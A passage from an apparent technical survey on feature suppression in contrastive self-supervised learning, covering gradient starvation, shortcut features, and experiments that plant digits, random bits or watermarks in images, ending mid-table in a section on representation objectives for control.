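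Ordinary augmentations change some features more than others. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (*InfoNCE*, 2024) simulated this by letting five of ten latent coordinates vary more between partners than the other five. An encoder trained with the InfoNCE loss lost the more variable coordinates almost completely, while one trained with a modified loss that learns a separate weight for each output dimension recovered both groups. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the modified loss raised the average accuracy of probes for the augmentations from 57.7% to 80.5%, where guessing gives 50%. But accuracy on the object classes fell from 90.9% to 88.4%, so recovering more of the latent features does not always make a representation better for a particular task.

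### Equal losses and unequal representations

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* that more than one encoder can reach the lowest loss. Their proof does not assume uniform features or unlimited negatives, but it does assume that no augmented copy could have come from two different images. Under that assumption, swapping the vectors of some dog and cat images leaves the loss unchanged. If the output has few dimensions compared with the number of images, some such swap makes a linear classifier almost useless. The encoder may still give each image its own vector, so this failure concerns what a linear classifier can recover and need not involve suppression in the strict sense.

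Real augmentations nearly meet this assumption. Saunshi and colleagues trained networks to match an augmented copy to its original among 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of the same class, and the networks were right more than 99.5% of the time.

They also built an artificial task in which each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The label depends on the first few values, and augmentation shrinks all the others by a random factor. The table compares two encoders they constructed by hand with three they trained.

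| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed, keeps the relevant values | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed, spurious | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, left the loss almost unchanged but raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. The linear encoder had the highest loss of the five but almost perfect accuracy, because it is too simple to represent the spurious solutions.

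Saunshi and colleagues added a few pseudorandom pixels to each CIFAR-10 photograph so that every augmented copy could be matched to its source. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer reached a much lower contrastive loss than a ResNet-18, but their class accuracy was close to chance. The ResNet, a convolutional network with more built-in assumptions about images, classified the photographs well even though its loss stayed far from the minimum.

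## Gradient starvation and the order in which features are learned

Encoders with different features can reach the same contrastive loss, so the features an encoder learns also depend on how training proceeds. Training starts from small random weights and uses the gradient to change them step by step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Gradient starvation arises because, with a cross-entropy loss such as InfoNCE, an example that the network already handles with confidence contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

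### Rare features in a classifier

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, which studied networks trained on labels. They analysed a two-class classifier with one hidden layer. In their setup, every example of class 1 contains a feature x₁, and a fraction λ also contains a feature x₂. Neither feature occurs in class 2, so x₂ alone is enough to identify class 1.

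Let a and b measure how strongly the hidden layer responds to x₁ and x₂, and let z be the weight that connects this response to the output. During training they grow at the rates

a′ = λz / (1 + exp(z(a + b))) + (1 − λ)z / (1 + exp(za))

b′ = λz / (1 + exp(z(a + b)))

The factor 1/(1 + exp(z(a + b))) is the probability the network still assigns to the wrong class when both features are present. As a grows, this probability shrinks, and b almost stops growing even if the network has barely learned x₂. Rarity alone would not stop b from growing, because any examples with x₂ but not x₁ would supply a strong gradient until the network had learned x₂.

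Suppose training stops once the network gives every class 1 example a probability of at least 1 − δ. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, an example containing only x₂ then gets a probability of at most

1 / (1 + exp(−λ ln((1 − δ)/δ)))

If one example in ten contains x₂ and training continues to 99.99% confidence, this limit is 72%. If one in a hundred contains it, the limit is 52%, barely above chance. The limit rises towards 100% as training continues, so in this model starvation technically only delays the learning of x₂. But reaching 99% confidence on x₂ in the one-in-ten case would require the remaining doubt about x₁ to fall to about 10⁻²⁰. No realistic training run would get there, because the output grows roughly with the logarithm of training time.

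To test the idea on images, the researchers brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats and trained a standard deep network to tell them apart. The network classified all the altered test photographs correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers concluded that it relied exclusively on brightness, the most frequent feature. But brightness is also much simpler than whiskers or body shape, so the experiment does not show that frequency was the cause. The researchers measured only the final classifications, so the experiment also does not show that the hidden layers lacked information about shape.

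### A small shift that hides the second axis

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) developed the idea into a general theory of competition between features. Their introductory example has two classes of points in a plane that no straight line can separate. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical axis. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, leaving a gap just wide enough for a straight line, the network used only the horizontal axis, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, another optimiser and other architectures did not restore the curved boundary.

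Their mathematical argument concerns a very wide network, whose output is approximately a linear function of its weights. They split the training data into independent directions, which they call features, and measure the strength of each one. Training minimises

Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−mᵢ)) + (c/2)‖θ‖²

where mᵢ is the output for example i, counted as positive if it favours the right class, θ is the list of weights, and c sets the amount of weight decay. At the minimum, θ is a weighted sum of the training examples, in which example i counts in proportion to αᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(mᵢ)), the probability the network gives to the wrong class. If a strong feature makes an example easy to classify, αᵢ is small, and the example adds little to the network's response to any other feature it contains.

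For example, suppose every example contains the same two features, the classifier is linear, and c is 0.1. If both features have a squared strength of 1, each contributes 1.06 to the output. If one feature's squared strength rises to 9 while the other's stays at 1, the weaker feature's contribution falls to 0.34.

Pezeshki and colleagues say one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. They prove that when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the examples, the stronger one starves the weaker. This result describes the end of training, so the effect is permanent, but it may be tiny, because the definition counts any reduction as starvation.

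### Spectral decoupling

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the network's outputs:

Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−mᵢ)) + (c/2) Σᵢ mᵢ²

In the equations for the wide network, each αᵢ now changes independently of the others. With c = 0.01, the best value of every mᵢ is 3.36, which corresponds to 97% confidence. A network that relies on one strong feature exceeds this value on some examples and falls short on others, so it can lower the loss by using other features to even out its outputs.

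| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary images | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, images altered to fool the network | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, images altered to fool the network | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Coloured digits, colour cue reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Hair colour in CelebA, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

In the coloured-digit task, colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0% accuracy, and label noise limited accuracy to 75%. On coloured images with no digit, both the ordinary network and the one with spectral decoupling were right 9.4% of the time, so both had learned the colour cue. The ordinary network's predictions from colour were completely confident. Those of the network with spectral decoupling were less so, and the digit's shape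 could outweigh the colour.

These results fit the theory, but a penalty on confident outputs could also help in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that they had access to the test environment when they chose the settings for the coloured digits. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which blond men made up 0.85% of the training images, they used a variant with four tuned settings. This variant lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

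### The gradient of InfoNCE

Neither of these theories covers contrastive learning, but InfoNCE is also a cross-entropy. If p is the probability given to the partner and pⱼ the probability given to negative j, the gradients with respect to the scores are

∂L/∂s₊ = −(1 − p)

∂L/∂sⱼ = pⱼ

The negatives' probabilities add up to 1 − p, where p is the positive's probability. The gradients through the anchor's scores all share the factor 1 − p, so they approach 0 as p approaches 1. *Decoupled Contrastive Learning* (Yeh, Hong et al., 2021) isolated this factor and measured it in a trained SimCLR model. Its values clustered towards 0 in small batches and towards 1 in large ones.

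For the earlier example of an encoder that has learned only a feature with K = 256 equally likely values, the average of 1 − p over all anchors is

1 − (K/N)[1 − (1 − 1/K)^N]

| Candidates N | Anchors with no gradient | Average 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 78% | 0.11 |
| 256 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 1,024 | 2% | 0.75 |
| 4,096 | 0% | 0.94 |

The signal for learning the player's position is weakest in the small batches, where the first feature also brings the loss closest to its minimum. Loose bounds and gradient starvation are therefore compatible explanations for this example, since loose bounds describe how far the loss can still fall and gradient starvation describes how strongly training pushes it down.

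The calculation assumes that scores can be as large as necessary, but SimCLR's cosine scores are bounded, which limits p. At a temperature of 0.5 with 64 candidates, p cannot exceed 0.46, even if the partner's vector matches the anchor's and every negative points the opposite way. Training can therefore stop improving while 1 − p is still large, because the pushes on the vectors cancel out. At a temperature of 0.1, p can come very close to 1, so the calculation is more reliable.

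Yeh and colleagues removed the common factor by leaving the partner out of the sum in the loss's denominator. On ImageNet, this raised SimCLR's probe accuracy from 61.8% to 65.9% with batches of 256, and from 65.1% to 66.1% with batches of 1,024. Starvation would predict the larger gain with smaller batches. But the change restores the gradient's size without directing it toward a missing feature. If the clock already separates all the negatives, an encoder can lower the new loss by pushing the clock readings further apart. The probes tested only object classes, so they do not show whether the encoder learned features it had previously suppressed.

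A larger batch also helps less if it does not bring in more of the negatives that matter. *Concrete Jungle* (2026) examines training with hard negatives, chosen because they closely resemble the true match. The gradient from these negatives was above 32% of the pull towards the true match with batches of 256, but below 20% with batches of 1,024. Yet the smaller batches lowered performance on general visual tasks by about 2%. In the example with 256 values, the number of useful negatives grows with the batch, so this dilution does not occur.

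### Delay and permanent loss

Whether a network eventually learns a starved feature depends largely on the examples where the shortcut fails. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studied this with lists of +1s and −1s. In one task, the product of ten entries always gives the label, and the product of four others is a simpler shortcut that usually agrees with the label. The network learned the reliable feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or agreed with the label more often. But even when the shortcut agreed 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the reliable feature perfectly. It also kept the shortcut, in a separate group of neurons.

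*Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (2023) describes a network that still relied on a shortcut after its training loss had fallen to about 10⁻⁹. The training data contained a stable feature that predicted the label perfectly and a shortcut that predicted it only most of the time. The network classified most examples by the shortcut and overfitted to the exceptions, so it did worse than chance when the shortcut's correlation with the label reversed. The paper attributes this to gradient descent's tendency to find the solution with the largest margin, which is the widest gap between the classes for a given size of weights. Relying on the shortcut gave a wider gap because it varied on a larger scale than the stable feature.

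The two studies differ in that Qiu and colleagues drew new examples throughout training, so their network could not memorise the exceptions. More training also does not guarantee that a network learns the true rule if exceptions are very rare, according to LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their model, the label depends on whether two entries differ, and a third entry serves as the shortcut. They prove that if the share of exceptions shrinks fast enough as the inputs get longer, the network gets almost all exceptions wrong even after enough training to learn the true rule on its own. The theorem does not cover longer training. For a fixed share of exceptions, they present preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule.

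*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes the switch from a shortcut to a more complex feature as a trade-off between the number of bits needed to describe the model and the number needed to correct its predictions on the data. If a richer model takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits of correction per example, it needs fewer bits in total once there are more than 20,000 examples. If the shortcut already predicts perfectly, the richer model saves nothing and needs more bits in total however many examples there are. In tests with coloured digits, networks switched features in the predicted order.

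In contrastive learning, the exceptions are the anchors with at least one negative that the shortcut cannot separate from the partner. Under the earlier assumption of sixty equally likely clock readings in Boxing, about 65% of anchors in a batch of 64 have such a negative, and the average of 1 − p is 0.38. This signal is substantial, and the encoder cannot easily memorise the exceptions because the negatives change from batch to batch. On this estimate, the clock should delay learning of the boxers' positions but not prevent it. If a shortcut had a different value for every image, there would be no exceptions, and the loss of other features could be permanent.

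If the trade-off that Marty and colleagues describe also held for contrastive learning, batch size would affect how long the delay lasts. In the example with 256 values, learning the position lowers the loss about fifteen times as much in a batch of 4,096 as in a batch of 64, so with the smaller batches the encoder would need about fifteen times as many anchors before the position was worth learning.

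Classification experiments can overstate how completely a network has lost a feature, because the network may represent the feature without using it for its predictions. In a test from 2020, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a truck, and networks appeared to ignore the photograph entirely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this test with a method that ranks a network's learned features, and finds that the networks generally attend to the photograph. A linear probe of the hidden layers is therefore a better test of starvation than accuracy on images without the shortcut.

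There is also evidence of such competition from contrastive learning itself. In *Whence the Voice?*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to match video frames with their soundtracks when two objects were making sounds at once. The model located one source and largely missed the other, which they attribute to the bias of gradient descent towards simple solutions. They then used the first source's location to separate out the rest of the frame, and trained further parts of the model to find the second source there. The second source was therefore learnable once the first no longer dominated. But the extra training also changed the architecture and the loss, so the result does not show that starvation alone had hidden the second source.

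### Suppression through a preference for small weights

Xue and colleagues prove that an encoder can omit a feature for a reason that does not involve the factor 1 − p. In their model, each input is a sum of features and noise:

x = yφ₁v₁ + uφ₂v₂ + ρφₖvₖ + ξ

The signs y, u and ρ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. In their example, y distinguishes dogs from cats and u distinguishes fluffy animals from smooth ones. The third term is an irrelevant feature, such as a background of grass or forest, chosen at random for each input from K − 2 such features. The directions v are at right angles to one another, each φ sets a feature's strength, and ξ is noise. Augmentation redraws the noise and leaves the features unchanged.

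The encoder is linear, f(x) = Wx + b, with d outputs. Its loss is the spectral contrastive loss, a simpler relative of InfoNCE:

L = −2E[f(x)ᵀf(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)ᵀf(x′))²]

where x⁺ is the partner of x and x′ an unrelated input. If there are fewer outputs than features, the encoder has to leave some out. All features survive augmentation equally well, so different selections can reach the same minimum loss, but they need weights of different sizes. Ignoring noise, each feature that the encoder uses has to produce an output with a variance of 1. A feature with a variance of 4 needs a weight of 0.5 for this, while one with a variance of 0.25 needs a weight of 2.

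The theorem ranks the variances of the features together with a constant of 1 for the offset b. The class feature has variance φ₁², and each irrelevant feature has variance φₖ²/(K − 2), because it appears in only some of the inputs. If the class feature is not among the d largest entries, then with high probability some encoder with the lowest possible loss captures it, but the one among them with the smallest weights omits it completely. Since that encoder is linear and the features are independent, no probe could recover the class from its outputs.

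This result applies to the minimum with the smallest weights, which gradient descent may not reach. In simulations with the linear encoder, gradient descent behaved as the theorem predicts. The encoder's response to the class feature dropped once an irrelevant feature had a larger variance, and when the two variances were equal, either feature could dominate. Xue and colleagues say researchers have not yet agreed on whether gradient descent generally leads to small weights for losses of this type. Wu and colleagues say existing guarantees about which features an encoder retains depend on specific assumptions about the data, the model and the training method.

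The theorem suggests that more outputs should help. Xue and colleagues planted one random bit in each CIFAR-100 image. Making the network and its output 32 times as wide raised accuracy on the broad classes from 23.5% to 57.4%. A wider network can also learn more complex features, so the improvement is not due to the additional outputs alone.

Their second theorem shows that the encoder with the smallest weights can omit the class feature however many outputs it has. This happens when there are so many irrelevant features that almost every training example has its own, and augmentation disturbs the class feature but not the irrelevant ones. In photographs, this could happen if each animal had a distinctive background that cropping and recolouring left intact. The remedy would be an augmentation that disrupts the background.

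### Learning features one at a time

Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, followed the whole course of training in a model simple enough to solve exactly. They used a version of Barlow Twins, a method without negatives that trains each output to agree between the two views and to be uncorrelated with the other outputs. For a linear encoder, the problem separates into independent directions in the data. Each direction j has an eigenvalue γⱼ, which is large if the inputs vary strongly along that direction and the variation is the same in both views. If the encoder starts out aligned with the leading directions, the loss is

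L = Σⱼ (1 − γⱼsⱼ²)²

where sⱼ is the encoder's response to direction j. From a small starting value sⱼ(0), the response hardly changes until about the time

τⱼ = −ln(sⱼ(0)²γⱼ) / (8γⱼ)

and then rises quickly to its final value. The loss falls in a series of steps, one for each direction. If sⱼ(0)² is one millionth, a direction with an eigenvalue of 1 appears at time 1.7 and one with an eigenvalue of 0.1 at time 20, about twelve times as late.

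In this model, a weak direction is learned late only because its own eigenvalue is small, and strong directions do not slow it down as long as the encoder has unused outputs. But an encoder with d outputs learns only the d strongest directions. The loss is then zero, so no gradient remains and the other directions are never learned. Of all the encoders with zero loss, the one that training reaches from small random weights has the smallest weights. This supports the assumption that Xue and colleagues needed, though for a different loss and through an argument that Simon and colleagues describe as informal.

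They saw similar steps in deep networks when they trained ResNet-50 encoders on STL-10, a collection of small photographs, with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg. When the initial weights were small, the vectors gained one dimension at a time with all three methods, and the hidden layers changed in step with the outputs. With ordinary initial weights and learning rates, the dimensions still appeared in sequence, but sometimes a few at once. BYOL did not immediately show the same pattern.

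These experiments show that the number of dimensions grows in steps, but not which features of a scene the dimensions represent. The theory only partly predicted the learned directions. Even a prediction based on the network after training captured just over half of the space spanned by the ResNet encoders' outputs. A scene feature such as a boxer's position may be spread over many directions, each with a small eigenvalue, while a clock in a fixed place may need only a few. That could explain why an encoder learns the clock first even though the boxers fill more pixels, but testing it would require measuring the eigenvalues for both features in the network's internal representation of the frames.

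## Experiments with features planted in still images

The surest way to test whether one feature suppresses another is to add the suspected shortcut to the training images and vary only that. Chen and colleagues did this with three sets of images in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*. They trained encoders mainly with SimCLR and tested them with linear probes.

### Handwritten digits on photographs

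The first dataset, DigitOnImageNet, adds handwritten digits from MNIST to ImageNet photographs. Each photograph has one digit image copied to nine fixed places before cropping and colour distortion, so both views usually contain it. An encoder could then match the views by the digit or by the photograph's own content.

The researchers varied the number of different digit images from one to 60,000. If every photograph carries the same digit image, that image does not help the model find a photograph's partner. With 60,000 digit images, a given photograph has a less than 2% chance of sharing its digit image with any other in a batch of 1,024.

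As the number of digit images rose, the probes recognised digits better and ImageNet classes much worse. Chen and colleagues plot these results but give no exact figures. The improvement on digits could also be due to the encoder seeing more handwriting during training. The decline on ImageNet classes is better evidence of suppression, because it grew with the number of digit images while the photographs, architecture and loss stayed the same.

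A network trained on the ImageNet labels did about equally well however many digit images there were, so the digits did not hide the objects. This does not show that supervised learning is immune to shortcuts, because the digits presumably gave no information about the labels and training therefore did not favor using them. Robinson and colleagues point out that supervised networks suppress features too, and that the choice of positive pairs and negatives in contrastive learning adds another source of bias.

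### Several equal digits and one growing digit

Having several objects in an image is not enough to cause suppression. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues placed one to sixteen MNIST digits, each 28 pixels wide, on a canvas 112 pixels wide, either at random, where they could overlap, or in separate cells of a grid. The table gives probe accuracy on images with a single digit. An untrained network scored 18%.

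| Digits per training image | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, random places | 98.9% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| SimCLR, grid | 98.3% | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| Supervised, random places | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Supervised, grid | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 92.4% |

SimCLR's accuracy stayed at about 99% with up to eight digits, so it can learn from images in which several objects could each help with the matching. But the digits were all the same size, and an encoder that has learned to recognise one can recognise the others in the same way. The probes were also given only one digit at a time, so they do not show whether the vector for a canvas with eight digits holds information about all of them.

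Chen and colleagues then used two digits. They kept one 20 pixels wide and increased the width of the other from 20 to 80 pixels. The table shows how well probes recognised the digit that stayed at 20 pixels.

| Width of the other digit | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 97.6% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 74.5% | 39.9% |
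| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.7% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

With a temperature of 0.2, most of the drop came between 50 and 60 pixels, and by 70 pixels SimCLR was barely better than an untrained network. Accuracy on the growing digit never fell below 97.7% at either temperature. The probes for the small digit used images with only that digit on the canvas, so the large digit could not have interfered during the test. The encoder had not learned to represent small digits in a form that a linear probe could use.

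A larger digit also covers more of the canvas. If each digit can appear anywhere it fits, the squares around the two digits overlap in about 14% of images when both are 20 pixels wide and in 89% when one is 80 pixels wide. Overlap is unlikely to explain the drop, because the supervised network still recognised the small digit 99% of the time, and SimCLR reached 96.4% with sixteen digits in random places, where overlap is common. Random cropping does not explain it either, because it cuts the small digit out of a view equally often whatever the size of the other digit. However, a large digit is more likely to remain in both views, which makes it a more reliable cue as well as a more prominent one.

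The lower temperature delayed the drop, but the result was about one percentage point worse when the digits were equal. This agrees with the calculation for an encoder that has learned only a clock, in which other features could reduce the loss only a little at a high temperature.

### Random bits in extra channels

The third dataset, RandBit, gives precise control over the amount of planted information. For each image, Chen and colleagues drew a random n-bit integer, which can take 2ⁿ values. They stored each bit in its own extra channel, alongside the red, green and blue ones, and repeated it at every pixel. Augmentation altered only the colour channels, so both views had the same number, and any crop contained all of it.

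Planting a number only a few bits long in each image sharply lowered probe accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the encoder ignored the picture completely before the number reached 15 bits. The nominal bit count overstates the information in longer numbers, because different images sometimes receive the same one. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can carry at most 15.6 bits this way.

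RandBit changes how much information the planted feature carries while keeping its form equally simple. The growing digit changes in size while the number of possible digits stays fixed, so it mainly varies how easily or reliably the feature can be read. Both manipulations produced suppression, so both properties seem to matter. The clock in Boxing carried a lot of information and could also be read easily or reliably.

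Chen and colleagues tried to prevent the effect by changing the training method. Momentum contrast, which keeps vectors from earlier batches as additional negatives, did not help, even with up to 131,072 stored vectors. CIFAR-10 has fewer images than that, so the largest memory must have held several vectors from some images, possibly including the anchor image.

They also replaced the part of the loss that spreads the vectors out with a sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the vectors onto random directions, sorts the results and compares them with sorted samples from a uniform distribution. This distance has no softmax over candidates, but it did not prevent suppression either. Lowering the temperature or giving the spreading term more weight helped slightly but reduced accuracy when there were no planted bits.

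Two methods that do not use negatives gave opposite results. BYOL also suffered from suppression in preliminary experiments, though Chen and colleagues give no figures for these. A variational autoencoder of the same size was hardly affected on MNIST. Knowing the planted number does not help an autoencoder reconstruct a digit. Pixel prediction had a similar advantage over whole-frame contrast for the boxers' positions.

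### Batch size and the ln N ceiling

Chen and colleagues attribute the RandBit result to saturation. On their project page, they say the model quickly learns the added bits and then stops improving. To study saturation on its own, they trained encoders on images of nothing but random bits, using only the part of the loss that spreads the vectors out. The loss stopped falling after a few bits. They conclude that each additional bit requires a batch about twice as large, and that 30 bits would need one of more than a billion images.

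This is the ln N ceiling expressed in bits, and it also predicts how batch size should affect RandBit. If the encoder has learned only the planted number, and M other images in the batch have the same number as the anchor, the encoder cannot distinguish their 2M views from the anchor's partner. The lowest possible average loss is then E[ln(1 + 2M)], assuming that scores can be as large as necessary. The table gives this value in nats. Features of the picture could reduce the loss by at most this amount.

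| Planted bits | Batch of 128 | Batch of 1,024 | Batch of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.07 | 4.16 | 6.24 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 2.77 |
| 15 | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

On this account, raising the batch size from 128 images to 8,192 should let the encoder tolerate about six more planted bits. Chen and colleagues tested this range on CIFAR-10 and found that no batch size avoided the damage. The ceiling predicts this result for 15 bits, because even the largest batch leaves only 0.26 nats.

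The ceiling does not explain why even a few bits do harm. With five bits, the picture could still lower the loss by 2.07 nats in the smallest batch and by three times as much in the largest. Gradient starvation does not explain it either, because the factor 1 − p, which scales the gradient, would still average 0.85 in a batch of 128. On DigitOnImageNet, batch size had a negligible effect on the balance between digits and objects, although both accounts predict that larger batches would favour the objects, at least when many photographs share each digit image.

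The bounded range of SimCLR's cosine scores may explain part of the discrepancy. But Chen and colleagues tested temperatures as low as 0.05, where the bound should matter much less, and found only a slight improvement.

Limited space in the representation may also explain the suppression. Xue and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10 images with only two planted bits. Two bits can lower the loss by at most 1.39 nats, so they cannot saturate it in an ordinary batch. A narrow network still reached only 34.4% accuracy on the finer classes, while one 32 times as wide, with a correspondingly larger output, reached 76.7%. Some of this gain may come from the network's width rather than its larger output. On MNIST, a larger output reduced the suppression when there were few planted bits but not when there were 15. Xue and colleagues compare the 15-bit case to their theorem about irrelevant features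 that are almost unique to each image.

Batch size also matters little on ordinary photographs. Chen and colleagues trained with a three-layer projection head for 800 passes through ImageNet. They got probe accuracies of 71.0%, 70.9% and 71.3% with batches of 512, 1,024 and 2,048, even though the ceiling rises by 1.39 nats over that range.

### A watermark for every image

A later experiment tested the extreme case, in which each image carries its own mark. In *Zero-Flow Encoders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a different patch of random colours to the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 image. The patch was 10 pixels wide and covered about a tenth of the image. They used only mild augmentations, random mirroring and crops that kept at least 80% of the image, with no colour distortion, so the patch was easy to use for matching.

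SimCLR's loss fell quickly to near zero on the marked images and much more slowly on the originals, which shows that the patch made the matching task easy. The loss can get so low because the score, in the formula that Wang and colleagues give, is an inner product without the usual scaling to unit length. To find out what the encoders had learned, they used three other datasets, with a patch covering a ninth of each image. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes after training on clean and on marked images.

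| Dataset | Guessing | SimCLR, clean → marked | Zero-flow, clean → marked | Masked autoencoder, clean → marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 10% | 70.2% → 10.0% | 49.8% → 52.2% | 55.5% → 56.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.5% | 31.1% → 0.5% | 16.1% → 16.6% | 19.0% → 18.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 15.3% → 0.1% | 6.2% → 7.0% | 8.3% → 8.1% |

With the patches, SimCLR's accuracy was exactly at chance on all three datasets. Even untrained networks usually do a little better, as in the digit experiments, so the probes may have given every image the same label. A decoder could reconstruct the patch from SimCLR's vectors, though little else of the image, so total collapse does not seem to be the reason.

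Wang and colleagues' zero-flow encoder also encoded the patch but kept much more of the picture. It was robust to the patches, but SimCLR was about twice as accurate on clean TinyImageNet and ImageNet images. The masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, was about as robust as the zero-flow encoder and slightly more accurate, though it used a different architecture. SimCLR and zero-flow shared a small encoder with three convolutional layers, so their accuracies on ImageNet are far below those of the ResNet-50 models. The experiment tested only images with no patch or a unique patch, so it does not show how SimCLR would respond if many images shared each patch.

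### The zero-flow objective

Wang and colleagues aim for a representation of one view that keeps everything in that view that helps to predict the other. If X is the first view, Y the second and f the encoder, the condition is

p(X | Y) = p(X | f(Y))

The representation of the second view should be as useful for predicting the first view as the whole second view is. An encoder that keeps only the watermark does not meet this condition, because the second view also contains information about the rest of the first.

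To test the condition, they use rectified flow, a method from image generation that learns to move samples from one distribution to another. It draws X from the first distribution and X′ independently from the second, and takes a point on the straight line between them, Xₜ = (1 − t)X + tX′. A network then learns to predict the displacement X′ − X from that point. Halfway along the line, the best prediction is

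v(z) = E[X′ − X | X + X′ = 2z]

An example with two dice shows why this is useful. Suppose someone rolls them and reveals only the total. If the dice are identical, neither is more likely to be higher, so the expected difference between them is zero. If one die is loaded, the expected difference is nonzero for some totals. Wang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the halfway prediction is zero everywhere if and only if the two distributions are the same. They extend this result to the conditional distributions p(X | Y) and p(X | f(Y)).

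The training loss has two parts, averaged over t:

L = E‖X′ − X − uₜ(Xₜ, f(Y′), Y)‖² + ω(t) E‖uₜ(Xₜ, f(Y), Y)‖²

Here u is the network that predicts the displacement, and (X′, Y′) is an independent pair of views. The first part trains u to predict correctly. The second part pushes the predicted displacement towards zero when the representation comes from Y itself, and the weight ω(t) makes this effect strongest around the halfway point.

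Unlike InfoNCE, this objective has no perfect solution that leaves out a shared feature needed to predict the other view. That guarantee applies only if the condition can hold exactly, but Wang and colleagues deliberately make the encoder's output much smaller than the image to stop it from copying the whole view, so the encoder has to leave something out. Since the loss measures errors in pixels, the encoder will probably keep features that affect large areas and could still lose small objects. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they enforce the halfway condition only at sampled points, which worked in their experiments but lacks a rigorous justification. The method also needs a second network, which adds computation to training.

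### From planted features to natural ones

Planting a feature shows that it can cause suppression and how much of the feature is needed, but not how often natural images contain features like it. The numbers in RandBit are in every pixel, and no augmentation changes them. The watermarks are unique and always in the same corner. Few natural cues are so reliable, and Chen and colleagues concede that many of their datasets are "not fully realistic". Tonmoy similarly distinguishes earlier studies, which established suppression by manipulating inputs, from his own audio experiments, which examined how the structure of a training collection affects what a model learns.

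In Wu and colleagues' tests, SimCLR scored 27 percentage points below their method on artificial data but only one point below it on ordinary white blood cell images. A large effect in a test with planted features therefore does not reliably predict how much accuracy a method loses on natural data. Estimating that loss requires removing a natural cue and retraining, as in the experiments on colour histograms.

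## Experiments with contrastive losses in visual control tasks

In visual control tasks, an agent's return, the total reward it collects, is a more practical test of a representation than a probe. Researchers add distractors to these tasks too, such as shapes that drift across the screen or videos that play behind a simulated robot. But a low return doesn't show that a distractor acted as a shortcut, because some training objectives can be maximized without encoding a feature the agent needs, even when nothing on the screen competes with that feature.

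### Objectives that leave out what an agent needs

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, isolated this failure by assuming ample data and exact maximisation. Let Zₜ be the representation of the state at time t and Aₜ the agent's action. They analysed three objectives:

forward information = I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ)

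state-only information = I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ)

inverse information = I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ)

Forward information measures how well the current state and action together predict the next state. State-only information, which contrastive predictive coding and ST-DIM use, leaves out the action. Inverse information measures how well the agent's earlier action can be inferred from a later state.

A representation is sufficient if it merges two states only when every action has the same expected return in both, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. Rakelly and colleagues proved that maximising forward information always gives a sufficient representation, provided the reward depends only on the state. This holds because a representation that predicts future states as accurately as the full state does must also predict future rewards as accurately.

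The state-only objective has no such guarantee. The counterexample has four states and two actions that are equally common in the training data. From s₀ and s₃, the agent can reach s₁ or s₂, but the action that leads to s₂ from s₀ leads to s₁ from s₃. From s₁ and s₂, it can reach s₀ or s₃. Only s₂ gives a reward. The table compares a representation that separates all four states with one that merges s₀ and s₃. It gives the information in nats for an agent that visits all four states equally often.

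| Representation | State-only information | Forward information | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
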